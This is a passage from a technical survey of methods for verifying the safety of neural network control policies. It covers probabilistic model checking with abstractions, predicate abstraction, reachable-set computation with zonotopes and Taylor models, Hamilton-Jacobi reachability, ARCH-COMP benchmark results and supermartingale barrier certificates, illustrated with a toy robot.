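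Ranges found in this way can allow behaviour that the real system never shows. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, five cells are equally likely and none of the five sets fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is zero. The ranges therefore allow two of the regions to both have zero probability, although the real system enters one or the other at least a fifth of the time. If those two regions are safe and the others are not, the upper bound on failure is too high.

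One remedy is to add limits on the combined probability of groups of regions, such as "at least one fifth for these two together". Another is to keep each cell's probability fixed at one fifth and allow it to go to any region that the cell can lead to. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that fixing the cell probabilities gives brackets at least as narrow as group limits do, and the calculation is simpler.

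A region that contains both safe and unsafe states must count as unsafe when computing an upper bound on the failure probability, but not when computing a lower bound. A program that counts such regions as unsafe in both calculations gets a valid upper bound, but its lower figure may be higher than the true probability.

### Bounding a network's choice over a region

A neural policy may choose different actions in different parts of one region. Katz and colleagues assumed that it takes the worst of those actions, whereas Bacci and Parker split the region in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their algorithm, MOSAIC, analyses controllers whose hardware sometimes fails to carry out the chosen action correctly. In the experiments, the hardware carried out each action twice with probability 0.2.

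The calculation would be easy for a single starting state, since each step has two possible outcomes and seven steps therefore give at most 128 runs. But there are infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC covers them with boxes, each of which specifies a range for every state variable.

MOSAIC finds where in a box the network chooses a particular action by adding a final layer whose output is negative if the network chooses that action and positive if it doesn't. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on this output over the whole box. If both bounds are negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it never chooses the action there. If the bounds have opposite signs, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the calculation for each half.

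The limits are not exact, because the network's units are nonlinear. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input can be anywhere from −1 to 3, MOSAIC encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle whose upper side is the line from an output of 0 at input −1 to an output of 3 at input 3. For an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the triangle includes every output from 1 to 1.5. In a smaller box, the input to each unit varies less, so the limits are tighter.

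MOSAIC then builds an MDP whose states are boxes. The choices in each box are the pieces into which MOSAIC has cut it. Every piece has a single action, which leads to one new box with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2. A model checker computes the highest failure probability over all choices. This is an upper bound for every starting state, because one way of choosing the pieces matches the real behaviour from that state. If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and repeats the analysis on the parts.

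Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum with two state variables and a cart and pole with four, using networks with three layers of 64 units. Over a horizon of seven steps, the analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and up to 75,000 for the cart. In part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the failure probability was zero, so no run from there can fail within seven steps. Seven steps is very short for a balancing task, and the training episodes lasted up to 1,000. They left lower bounds to future work.

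*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities vary within a region, so the abstraction is an interval MDP. The method bounds the network's outputs with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that can represent each ReLU exactly with an on-off variable.

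With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters. If one action leads by between 1 and 2 points everywhere in the region, its probability lies between

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

When the ranges are too wide, the method splits the region. The experiments covered horizons of 6 to 20 steps. This method, too, proves only an upper bound, because the lowest failure probability in its interval MDP isn't necessarily a lower bound for the real system.

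### Predicate abstraction and an unbounded horizon

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute upper and lower bounds on the failure probability over an unbounded horizon. Their state variables are bounded integers. The policy is deterministic, while the environment is random and can also contain choices with no known probabilities, which an adversary makes. The bounds apply to the worst adversary and the worst allowed starting state, so testing that averages over starting states may give a much lower failure rate.

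The abstract states come from predicates, which are simple conditions such as $x + y \le 1$. States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same abstract state, so two predicates give at most four abstract states. The algorithm begins with one predicate, "the state is unsafe", and adds others as needed.

A constraint solver finds the abstract transitions by looking for at least one real state in which the policy chooses the action and the outcomes fall into the given abstract states. Different real states in one abstract state can lead to different places, and the adversary may pick the worst of them. The solver has to reason about the network, but only for one abstract transition at a time. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann named this as the main advantage of an earlier version without probabilities.

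The algorithm then computes the highest failure probability in the abstraction. If it is within the required limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the policy may be unsafe or the abstraction may be too coarse, and the algorithm must examine the counterexample to find out which.

#### Counterexamples made of many paths

When a safety claim doesn't involve probabilities, one path to an unsafe state is enough to refute it. A limit on a probability usually takes several. Suppose somebody claims that the original robot falls within four steps with a probability of at most 0.2 percent. It can fall in four ways:

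| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Centre, edge, fallen | 0.1% |
| Centre, centre, edge, fallen | 0.09% |
| Centre, centre, centre, edge, fallen | 0.081% |
| Centre, edge, centre, edge, fallen | 0.0099% |

The two most likely runs have a total probability of 0.19 percent, which isn't enough to refute the claim. Adding the third raises the total to 0.271 percent, which is enough. The algorithm likewise collects abstract paths, most likely first, until their total probability exceeds the limit.

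A counterexample in the abstraction may be spurious, meaning that the real system can't produce it. This can happen in four ways:

- The environment can't produce one of the paths, whatever the policy does.
- The environment could produce the path, but the policy chooses a different action somewhere along it.
- Each path is possible, but the environment doesn't allow enough of them from the same starting state.
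- The environment allows the paths from a shared starting state, but the policy doesn't follow them all from any one start.

For example, suppose the limit is 5 percent and the counterexample consists of two paths with probabilities of 3 and 4 percent, which together exceed the limit. If one path is possible only from starts on the left and the other only from starts on the right, no real start has a failure probability above 4 percent from these two paths. Before rejecting the counterexample, the algorithm also has to consider the probability of any paths it hasn't collected yet.

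When a counterexample is spurious, the algorithm adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together. A condition such as $x \le 3$ might be enough to separate the starts on the left from those on the right. The algorithm then rebuilds the abstraction and tries again. It checks the environment before the policy because questions about the network take longer to answer.

The check for a shared starting state under the policy examines only one set of paths, so it can reject a genuine counterexample. The algorithm then refines the abstraction and searches again, which takes extra time but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict. With finitely many states, it can't refine forever. Vinzent and colleagues prove that it always stops with a correct verdict, but not that it does so within a practical time.

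#### Results on 32 policies

To find a bracket automatically, the algorithm moves the limit up or down in steps of 0.05. Genuine counterexamples raise the lower bound, and finer abstractions reduce the upper bound. The search ends when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each analysis could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the blocks tasks, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and too many on the table is unsafe. In the sliding puzzle, tiles can slip into unsafe positions, and in the transport task, an overloaded truck can drop a package. The results include:

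| Task | Units per layer | Bracket | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 16 | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 s |
| Four blocks | 32 | [0.25, 0.27] | 33 s |
| Four blocks | 64 | [0.17, 0.19] | 7,553 s |
| Eight blocks | 32 | [0.95, 1] | 31,376 s |
| Transport | 16 or 32 | [0.1, 1] | not finished |

The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 instances. For ten of those, it bracketed the failure probability in [0.95, 1] or [0.99, 1], where only the lower bound is informative. Ten of the unfinished instances remained at [0.1, 1].

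Every lower bound on the failure probability was 0.1 or higher, so all 32 policies are far too unreliable for serious use, at least from their worst starting states. The experiments show that the method can expose a bad policy, but not whether it can prove that a good one has a failure probability as low as one in a thousand.

Examining counterexamples took more than half the time on six instances, and on eight the algorithm collected over 10,000 paths. Policies with a filter that removes impossible actions were especially difficult, and the algorithm did not finish on 9 of the 13. A user who needs only a yes or no for one limit on the failure probability can sometimes save time by checking that limit directly. For one four-block policy, checking a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds, compared with 1,145 for the full search.

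### General model checkers on the same tasks

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM, Storm and Modest. These tools don't accept a neural network as input, so the researchers rewrote each network as part of the model, with a variable for every neuron and internal steps to calculate its value. PRISM, Storm and one other tool can't handle real-valued variables, so the researchers also rounded the numbers for those three.

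The tools ran out of time or memory on every instance except a six-block task with a 16-unit network. Storm solved that task in 180 seconds, while predicate abstraction needed less than 80.

According to Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), verifying a neural policy is difficult because of state explosion and because even a single decision of the network is hard to analyse. A model that encodes the network has both problems. A tool that lists states one at a time has to work through the network's internal steps for each state. Decision diagrams probably help little, because a trained network's weights are unlikely to contain many repeated patterns.

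The type of network affects how well even a specialised verification method works. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained formula networks, whose hidden units are simple combinations of conditions with "and" or "or", to imitate ordinary neural policies. They then used predicate abstraction to check whether any run of either kind could fail, ignoring probabilities. Within 24 hours, the method reached a verdict for 5 of the 26 ordinary networks and for 12 or 16 of the formula networks, depending on how the formula networks were trained. In one case, using a formula network cut the time from 22,528 seconds to 43.

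COOL-MC avoids the problem by querying the network from outside, but it has to query it for every state the policy can reach. Putrich and colleagues report that a four-block task has at least 100 million states. At 32 milliseconds per state, the rate in the Crazy Climber experiment, querying 100 million states would take 37 days. Their largest task has at least $10^{45}$ states, although a policy may reach only a small fraction of them.

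In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into cells and train the network on the cells instead of the exact states. The policy then behaves identically throughout a cell, so a single query gives its exact action probabilities for every state in that cell. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method. However, the cells have to be built in before training, so the method doesn't work for an ordinary policy that already exists.

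### Using a bracket to make a decision

If the robot's chance of falling from the edge is always between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the rest of the table is correct, the probability that it falls within four steps is between 0.14 and 0.56 percent. Under these assumptions, the robot meets a limit of 1 percent and fails to meet a limit of 0.1 percent, but the bracket is too wide to show whether it meets a limit of 0.3 percent.

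Even a very wide bracket can be enough to decide against using a policy. If the bracket is [0.1, 1], the failure probability is at least 0.1, so the policy is unsuitable for any job that allows at most one failure in a hundred runs.

If the required limit lies inside the bracket, the way to narrow the bracket depends on why it is wide. Smaller regions can help if the cause is the grouping of states. Suppose the robot always turns back before reaching the outer half of the strip, and its chance of falling in the inner half is at most 0.01. Splitting the strip in two then reduces the upper bound from 0.56 to 0.28 percent. If the cause is uncertainty about how slippery the floor is, narrowing the bracket requires measuring the floor.

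An analysis that runs out of time may leave a wide bracket on the failure probability, even for a policy that is easy to judge by another method. Putrich and colleagues had no verdict on 21 of their ordinary networks after 24 hours each, but sampled runs were enough to find a failure in 18 of them.

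## Reachable sets: proofs that cover every run

A robot with a failure probability between 0.14 and 0.56 percent still falls occasionally. Reachability analysis is meant to prove the stronger claim that no run fails, so it covers every possible transition, regardless of how likely it is.

For the three-state robot, this is quick to do by hand. The robot starts at the centre. After one step, it can be at the centre or near an edge, and after two steps, it can also be on the ground. The path to the ground has a probability of only 0.001, but any nonzero probability rules out a proof that the robot never falls within two steps.

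Suppose instead that the robot always recovered from the edge. The reachable states would be the centre and the edge after one step, and the same two after two steps. No later step could add a new state, so the robot would be safe over every horizon, including an unbounded one. The proof would still hold if the robot visited the edge nine times as often, but it would fail if the chance of falling from there rose from zero to one in a trillion.

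### Pushing a set through the closed loop

A robot with a continuous position has infinitely many reachable states, so a program can't list them. It stores an enclosure instead, which is a simple shape that contains them all. The procedure has four steps:

1. Enclose the allowed starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the shape.
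3. Push the shape through the equations of motion, allowing for every action within those bounds and every permitted disturbance, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Check that the new shape contains no unsafe state, and return to step 2 until the horizon is reached.

If $f$ is one step of the closed loop, the true reachable sets satisfy $R_{t+1} = f(R_t)$. The computed sets satisfy

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} \supseteq f(\hat{R}_t), \qquad \hat{R}_0 \supseteq R_0.$$

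If $\hat{R}_t$ contains every state the system can be in at time $t$, then $\hat{R}_{t+1}$ contains every state it can be in one step later. The first enclosure contains all the starting states, so by induction every later enclosure contains the true reachable set. For a reach-avoid property, the last enclosure must also lie entirely inside the goal.

Most machines move continuously, but their policies act at fixed intervals, perhaps ten times a second. A proof also has to enclose the states the machine passes through between decisions. Otherwise, the proof could succeed even if the machine hits an obstacle between two safe positions.

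### Why boxes grow

Suppose a robot moves along a line across its platform. Its position $x$ is its distance from the centre in metres, negative on the left, and it falls if it goes more than 2 metres either way. At each step, a small network with two ReLU units chooses a move $u$, and the new position is $x + u$:

$$u = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

This is the same as $u = -0.5x$, so the robot halves its distance from the centre at every step. It can start anywhere from −1 to 1.

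The simplest enclosure is an interval for each quantity. In the first step, both units output between 0 and 1, so $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to a position between −1 and 1 gives a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. In the second step, the units output between 0 and 1.5, $u$ is between −0.75 and 0.75, and the position is between −2.25 and 2.25, although the real robot is within 25 centimetres of the centre. This enclosure extends past both edges of the platform, so the analysis can't prove the robot is safe.

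The error comes from pairing positions with moves that the network never chooses there. The interval calculation allows a robot at position 1 to move 0.5 metres further out, but the network chooses that move only at position −1. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) points out this weakness in earlier methods that applied the most extreme actions in every state, and instead bounds the network's output by linear functions of its input.

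For inputs between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ always lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. Treating the other unit in the same way gives

$$-0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.25.$$

The new position is therefore $0.5x$, give or take 0.25, which is between −0.75 and 0.75. The three calculations compare as follows:

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |
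| Intervals | ±1 | ±1.5 | ±2.25 |
| Linear bounds | ±1 | ±0.75 | ±0.56 |

The linear bounds are still too wide, but after one step they lie inside the starting range. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never leaves the range from −1 to 1. A set that the closed loop can't leave is called an invariant set, and finding one proves safety over an unbounded horizon.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

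With several state variables, a box also loses the relationships between them. Suppose a robot always moves right when it is on the left and left when it is on the right. A box around its possible positions and velocities would include a robot on the far right that is moving right, even though this never happens.

A zonotope can represent such a relationship. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators, and contains all the points

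$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

The generator (1, −0.5), for example, pairs each extra metre to the right with an extra half metre per second to the left. If the equations of motion are linear, a program can update a zonotope exactly by multiplying its centre and generators by a matrix. Each nonlinear operation adds generators to cover the approximation error. Tools occasionally merge small generators to keep the list short, which makes the enclosure a little larger.

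Taylor models can also represent curved relationships. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial $p$ together with an interval $I$ that contains its error over a given range. The polynomial's variables are usually the starting states, so the enclosure records how each later state depends on the starting state.

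Calculations with Taylor models enlarge the error intervals. Multiplying $(p_1, I_1)$ by $(p_2, I_2)$ gives the polynomial $p_1 p_2$ with the error interval

$$B(p_1)\,I_2 + B(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1 I_2,$$

where $B(p)$ is an interval that contains all the values of $p$. If a quantity is $x$ to within 0.1, and $x$ is between −1 and 1, its square is $x^2$ to within 0.21. One multiplication has more than doubled the error. Functions such as $1/\cos^2\theta$ need several operations, a network needs many more, and the next step starts from the enlarged intervals.

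### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set can also tighten these enclosures. In the line example, one cut at zero makes them exact. To the right of the cut, the first ReLU unit is always on and the second is always off, so the linear bounds equal the network's true output. The same is true on the left with the units reversed. Together, the two pieces give a range of ±0.25 after two steps.

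The computation needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the range of every variable gives four pieces for a pendulum with an angle and a speed, and 4,096 for a drone with twelve variables. Halving every range again gives 16 pieces for the pendulum and about 17 million for the drone. Practical tools therefore split only the variables that affect the result most.

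Everett and colleagues found that splitting can tighten the enclosures more than a tighter bound on the network does. For systems with linear equations of motion, they replaced the best earlier method with a looser but much faster calculation and used some of the saved time for splitting. This reduced the excess size of the enclosures by a factor of ten in half the computing time.

### Disturbances need a bound

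Suppose gusts of wind push the robot on the line by up to 0.1 metres at each step, in either direction. The analysis adds this range to the enclosure. After one step, the linear bounds give a position within 0.85 metres of the centre, which is inside the starting range. The robot therefore stays on the platform forever, whatever the pattern of gusts. The proof doesn't depend on how often strong gusts occur. Everett and colleagues likewise assume that the noise has known limits but an unknown distribution.

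Now suppose the gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. This distribution has no largest value, so every position is reachable after one step, including those beyond the edges. From position 1, the robot moves to 0.5, and only a gust of more than 1.5 metres, or 15 standard deviations, can push it off the right-hand edge. The probability of such a gust is about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, but because it is not zero, it is impossible to prove that no run fails.

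An engineer can get around this by choosing a limit on gust size and handling stronger gusts separately. With gusts of at most 0.5 metres, the robot always stays within 1 metre of the centre, because halving its distance leaves at most 0.5 metres and the gust adds at most 0.5 more. A stronger gust has a probability of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one such gust is about 0.06 percent, so the robot's failure probability is no higher than that. This doesn't prove that no run fails, and the bound becomes useless over an unbounded horizon because a stronger gust is then certain to occur. Supermartingales, which are functions of the state whose average value never rises, can handle unbounded noise more directly.

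The limit also has to hold for the real machine. If somebody sets it at 0.1 metres because the strongest gust in a week of measurements was 0.09, the proof doesn't cover a storm that exceeds it the following week.

### Working backwards from failure

An analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to find every state that leads to them, as Bak and Tran did for the aircraft system. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward in the same way to find the states from which even the best possible controller can't guarantee safety.

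For example, a robot rolls towards the edge at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs $v^2/(2a)$ = 2 metres to stop. If the edge is 1.5 metres away, the robot will fall whatever its policy does.

To find such states in general, the method uses a function $\ell(x)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the edge. The value function $V(x)$ is the lowest value that $\ell$ reaches during a run from $x$ when the controller keeps that minimum as high as it can and the disturbance pushes it as low as it can. For the braking robot, $V$ = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, because even the hardest braking stops it half a metre past the edge. If $V(x)$ is negative, the worst disturbance causes a failure under any controller.

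In discrete time, the calculation begins with $V_0(x) = \ell(x)$ and extends the horizon by one step in each round:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $u$ is the action and $w$ is the disturbance. As the time steps shrink to zero, this formula becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation.

Programs usually solve the equation on a grid. With 100 points per state variable and eight bytes per point, four variables take 0.8 gigabytes of memory, five take 80 gigabytes and six take 8 terabytes. The method therefore becomes impractical beyond about five variables. A neural network can approximate the value function in more dimensions, but the approximation then needs checking. Even a grid solution contains numerical errors, so a strict proof has to bound them.

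#### The best controller and the deployed one

The value function describes what the best controller can achieve, which may be far better than what a trained policy does. The braking robot can still stop from 2.1 metres away, but a policy that waits until 1.9 metres to brake will send it over the edge. A positive value proves that a safe action exists, but it doesn't show that the learned policy chooses it.

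The platform robot with a choice of actions shows the same difference. The robot can wait safely at the centre forever, so the centre isn't one of the states from which failure is unavoidable in the worst case. The edge is one of those states because both actions there carry some risk of a fall. The trained policy chooses to work at the centre, which can move the robot to the edge, and from there it can fall.

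Le and colleagues therefore describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a way to design safe controllers. An engineer can use the value function to override a learned policy when the system gets too close to a state with a negative value. Any guarantee then applies to the policy and the override together. Replacing the maximum over $u$ with the policy's action would analyse the policy itself, but a grid-based computation would still be limited to about five variables.

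### The ARCH-COMP competition

Forward propagation can handle more variables. Its tools compete each year in ARCH-COMP, which has a category for systems with neural network controllers. In 2025, five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) took part with 12 benchmarks, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. All except NNV returned in 2026 and ran on the same benchmarks and hardware, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

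Some benchmarks come in several versions, which makes 23 instances. In both years, the tools together verified 14 of them, falsified seven and left two open. These are some of the results from 2026:

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Horizon | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 decisions | Verified | 0.5 to 3 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 decisions | Verified | 7 to 11 s |
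| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 decisions | Verified | 3 to 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 decisions | Verified by two tools | 135 to 412 s |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 decisions | Verified | 2 to 22 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 decisions | Verified by two tools | 33 to 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 decisions | Open | |

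The times exclude immrax, which uses a different model of the controller. The other verified instances are three versions of a cart with a rotating weight, a single pendulum, one of two double pendulums and three of eight aircraft encounters. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Many learned by imitating a conventional controller, but the navigation and docking policies came from reinforcement learning.

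One of the falsified instances is an airplane model with twelve state variables. The airplane leaves its permitted region within 0.7 seconds if every uncertain variable starts at its highest value. Three tools took seven seconds or less to find a violation. CORA and JuliaReach also compute a rigorous enclosure of the failing run, because rounding errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a false alarm.

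#### Small starting sets and narrow margins

A verdict can depend heavily on the size of the starting set. JuliaReach couldn't verify the quadrotor from the official starting set, in which six variables range over ±0.4. It succeeded when the ranges were reduced to ±0.004, which makes the set's volume a trillion times smaller. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour.

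The cart and pole has only four state variables, but its policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second horizon contains 500 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent decisions make the enclosures grow. CORA verified the task only with each starting range reduced to 40 percent of its official size, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original starting volume. The full task is one of the two open instances.

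The other is spacecraft docking, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Simulated runs look safe, but CORA's enclosure grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The small margin probably also contributes. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft can already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. An enclosure that overestimated the speed by two percent would cross it. JuliaReach did verify the task with the starting velocities halved.

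#### Training a network that is easier to verify

The two navigation policies have the same size and task, but the first was trained on single points and the second on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the set-trained policy in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained policy and 640 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained policy. If a policy can still be retrained, training it on sets may help more than using a faster tool.

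The tools changed little between the two competitions. JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the set of solved benchmarks stayed the same.

#### Different assumptions, different verdicts

In the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with various accelerations. The official requirement covers every possible response. To simplify the calculation, the tools analyzed only two rules for the pilot: always choose the middle acceleration, or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system under the first rule and found a violation under the second. Even a proof under both rules wouldn't cover a pilot who switches between them.

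The unicycle benchmark includes a small bounded disturbance. JuliaReach treated it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

The verdict can also depend on when the policy updates its action. In most of the analyses, the network chooses an action and holds it until the next decision, whereas immrax assumes that the network updates its action continuously. Immrax falsified the property for the single pendulum, which the other tools had verified. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops. For attitude control, the published results table lists a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text describes a successful verification.

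### How an enclosure suddenly explodes

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines why an enclosure can stay tight for many steps and then grow out of control within a few more. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the coefficients $\alpha_i$. They can therefore represent curves, such as the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, which ordinary zonotopes can't.

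Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope introduces no error. Smooth networks also contain functions that aren't polynomials, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A tool has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial and add an interval to cover the error. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate at the centre of the range but can be poor near its ends. Xie and Alanwar used Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole range.

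For a sigmoid on inputs from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid itself stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is wrong by at most 0.00044. Adding terms to the Taylor polynomial makes it worse, because a Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero, the distance to the imaginary inputs $\pm i\pi$ where the sigmoid becomes infinite. Xie and Alanwar prove that on wider intervals a Taylor polynomial of high degree can't meet a fixed error limit, but a Chebyshev polynomial of high enough degree always can.

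They tested both on the cart with a rotating weight from ARCH-COMP. From the official starting set, the two enclosures agreed to eight digits. When they made the starting set 82 times as wide, the Taylor enclosure was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev one for the first five steps. By the ninth step, it was 3.6 times as wide, and at the tenth, it passed the limit at which the program stops. The growth accelerates because a wide enclosure makes the polynomial less accurate, and the larger error makes the next enclosure wider. The Chebyshev enclosure lasted all ten steps, although it ended eight times as wide as the true reachable set.

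With a sigmoid controller, the largest starting set that could be carried through all ten steps was 76 times the official width for the Taylor version and 102 times for the Chebyshev version. In two other systems, the Chebyshev version produced a proof where the Taylor version returned "unknown".

The practical gain is smaller than the errors on a single sigmoid suggest. On most of the closed loops Xie and Alanwar tested, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets only about 5 to 22 percent wider than the Taylor version could. Its advantage was larger in their first experiments, before they improved the Taylor version's error bounds. Splitting the starting set in two can make up the difference. There is no gain for ReLU networks. In some cases, both enclosures exploded even though the true reachable set was shrinking to a point. Xie and Alanwar trace this to the box their program uses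 to carry errors from one step to the next, a problem that a better polynomial can't fix.

Their proofs are also narrower than most in ARCH-COMP because they apply only to a step-by-step simulation of the equations of motion. Extending them to continuous motion would require further error terms and an enclosure of the states between steps.

### Verified, falsified and unknown

For the robot on the line, the analysis shows that, in this model, the policy keeps the robot on the platform at every step, from every starting position within 1 metre of the centre and under every sequence of gusts of up to 0.1 metres per step. This result has no failure probability or confidence level attached, and it holds even for the rarest permitted sequence of gusts. It does not cover a gust of 0.11 metres or a start 1.1 metres from the centre.

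Reachability analysis gives the original three-state robot the verdict "falsified", with the run from the centre to the edge to the ground as evidence. A user who can accept a small risk has to calculate the failure probability by another method.

"Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a failing run. Xie and Alanwar stress that this verdict does not indicate whether the system is safe. Interval arithmetic gives "unknown" for the robot on the line after two steps, although the robot is heading straight for the centre. It would give the same verdict for a robot that goes over the edge from a few starting positions, if no simulated run started from one of them.

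## Certificate functions for continuous systems with random disturbances

If the gusts follow a normal distribution, the robot on the line can be at any position after one step, so propagating sets can't prove it safe. A certificate function can still bound the probability that the robot falls. The function assigns each state a number, low for safe states and high for dangerous ones, and the proof consists of inequalities about how that number changes on average. The proof doesn't require listing the states or computing which ones the robot can reach.

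The certificate for the robot with a task, in the section on model checking, consisted of two numbers, 0.10 for the centre and 0.11 for the edge. In a continuous system, a formula or a neural network has to supply the numbers.

### From an average to a probability

For a system with random disturbances, a barrier certificate is a function $V$ that is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state. From every safe state $s$, its average value after one step must also be no higher than its current value:

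$$E\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\big] \le V(s).$$

If each run stops when it fails, the values of $V$ along the run form a supermartingale, a random sequence that does not rise on average from one step to the next. $V$ can still rise in a particular run. For example, it jumps from 0.11 to 1 when the robot with a task falls from the edge. But the robot falls only once in 100 visits to the edge, and the average value of $V$ after a step from there is 0.109.

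Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this average into a probability. For a non-negative supermartingale and any level $\lambda > 0$,

$$P\big(V(s_t) \ge \lambda \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac{V(s_0)}{\lambda}.$$

We can prove the inequality by freezing the value of each run when it first reaches or exceeds λ. Freezing can't make the average rise, so the average stays at most $V(s_0)$. Each frozen run contributes at least λ to this average and every other run contributes at least zero, so the fraction of frozen runs times λ is at most $V(s_0)$. This bound holds for any number of steps, so it also holds over an unbounded horizon.

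On any failing run, $V$ reaches at least 1, so setting λ = 1 in Ville's inequality shows that the failure probability is at most $V(s_0)$. For the robot with a task, this bound is 10 percent, while the exact probability is 9.09 percent. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced this use of Ville's inequality in 2007.

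For the original robot, which has no task, the conditions require $V(2) \ge V(1)$ at the centre and $V(1) \ge 0.99\,V(2) + 0.01$ at the edge. Together they give $V(2) \ge 1$, so the bound is 100 percent. No better bound exists, because this robot is certain to fall eventually.

### Allowing a small rise at every step

Over a finite horizon, the condition can be weaker. Suppose the average value of $V$ may rise by up to $c$ per step. Then $V(s_t) + c\,(T-t)$ is a supermartingale, because the second term falls by $c$ at every step. It starts at $V(s_0) + cT$, and Ville's inequality gives

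$$P(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \le V(s_0) + cT.$$

For the original robot, let $V$ be 1 on the ground, 1/110 at the edge and 0 at the centre:

| From | Value now | Average after one step | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0.1 × 1/110 = 1/1100 | 1/1100 |
| Edge | 1/110 | 0.01 × 1 = 1/100 | 1/1100 |

With $c$ = 1/1100, the robot falls within four steps with probability at most 4/1100, or 0.364 percent, while the exact value is 0.281 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from robots near the edge after the fourth step. They haven't fallen, but each still adds 1/110 to the average.

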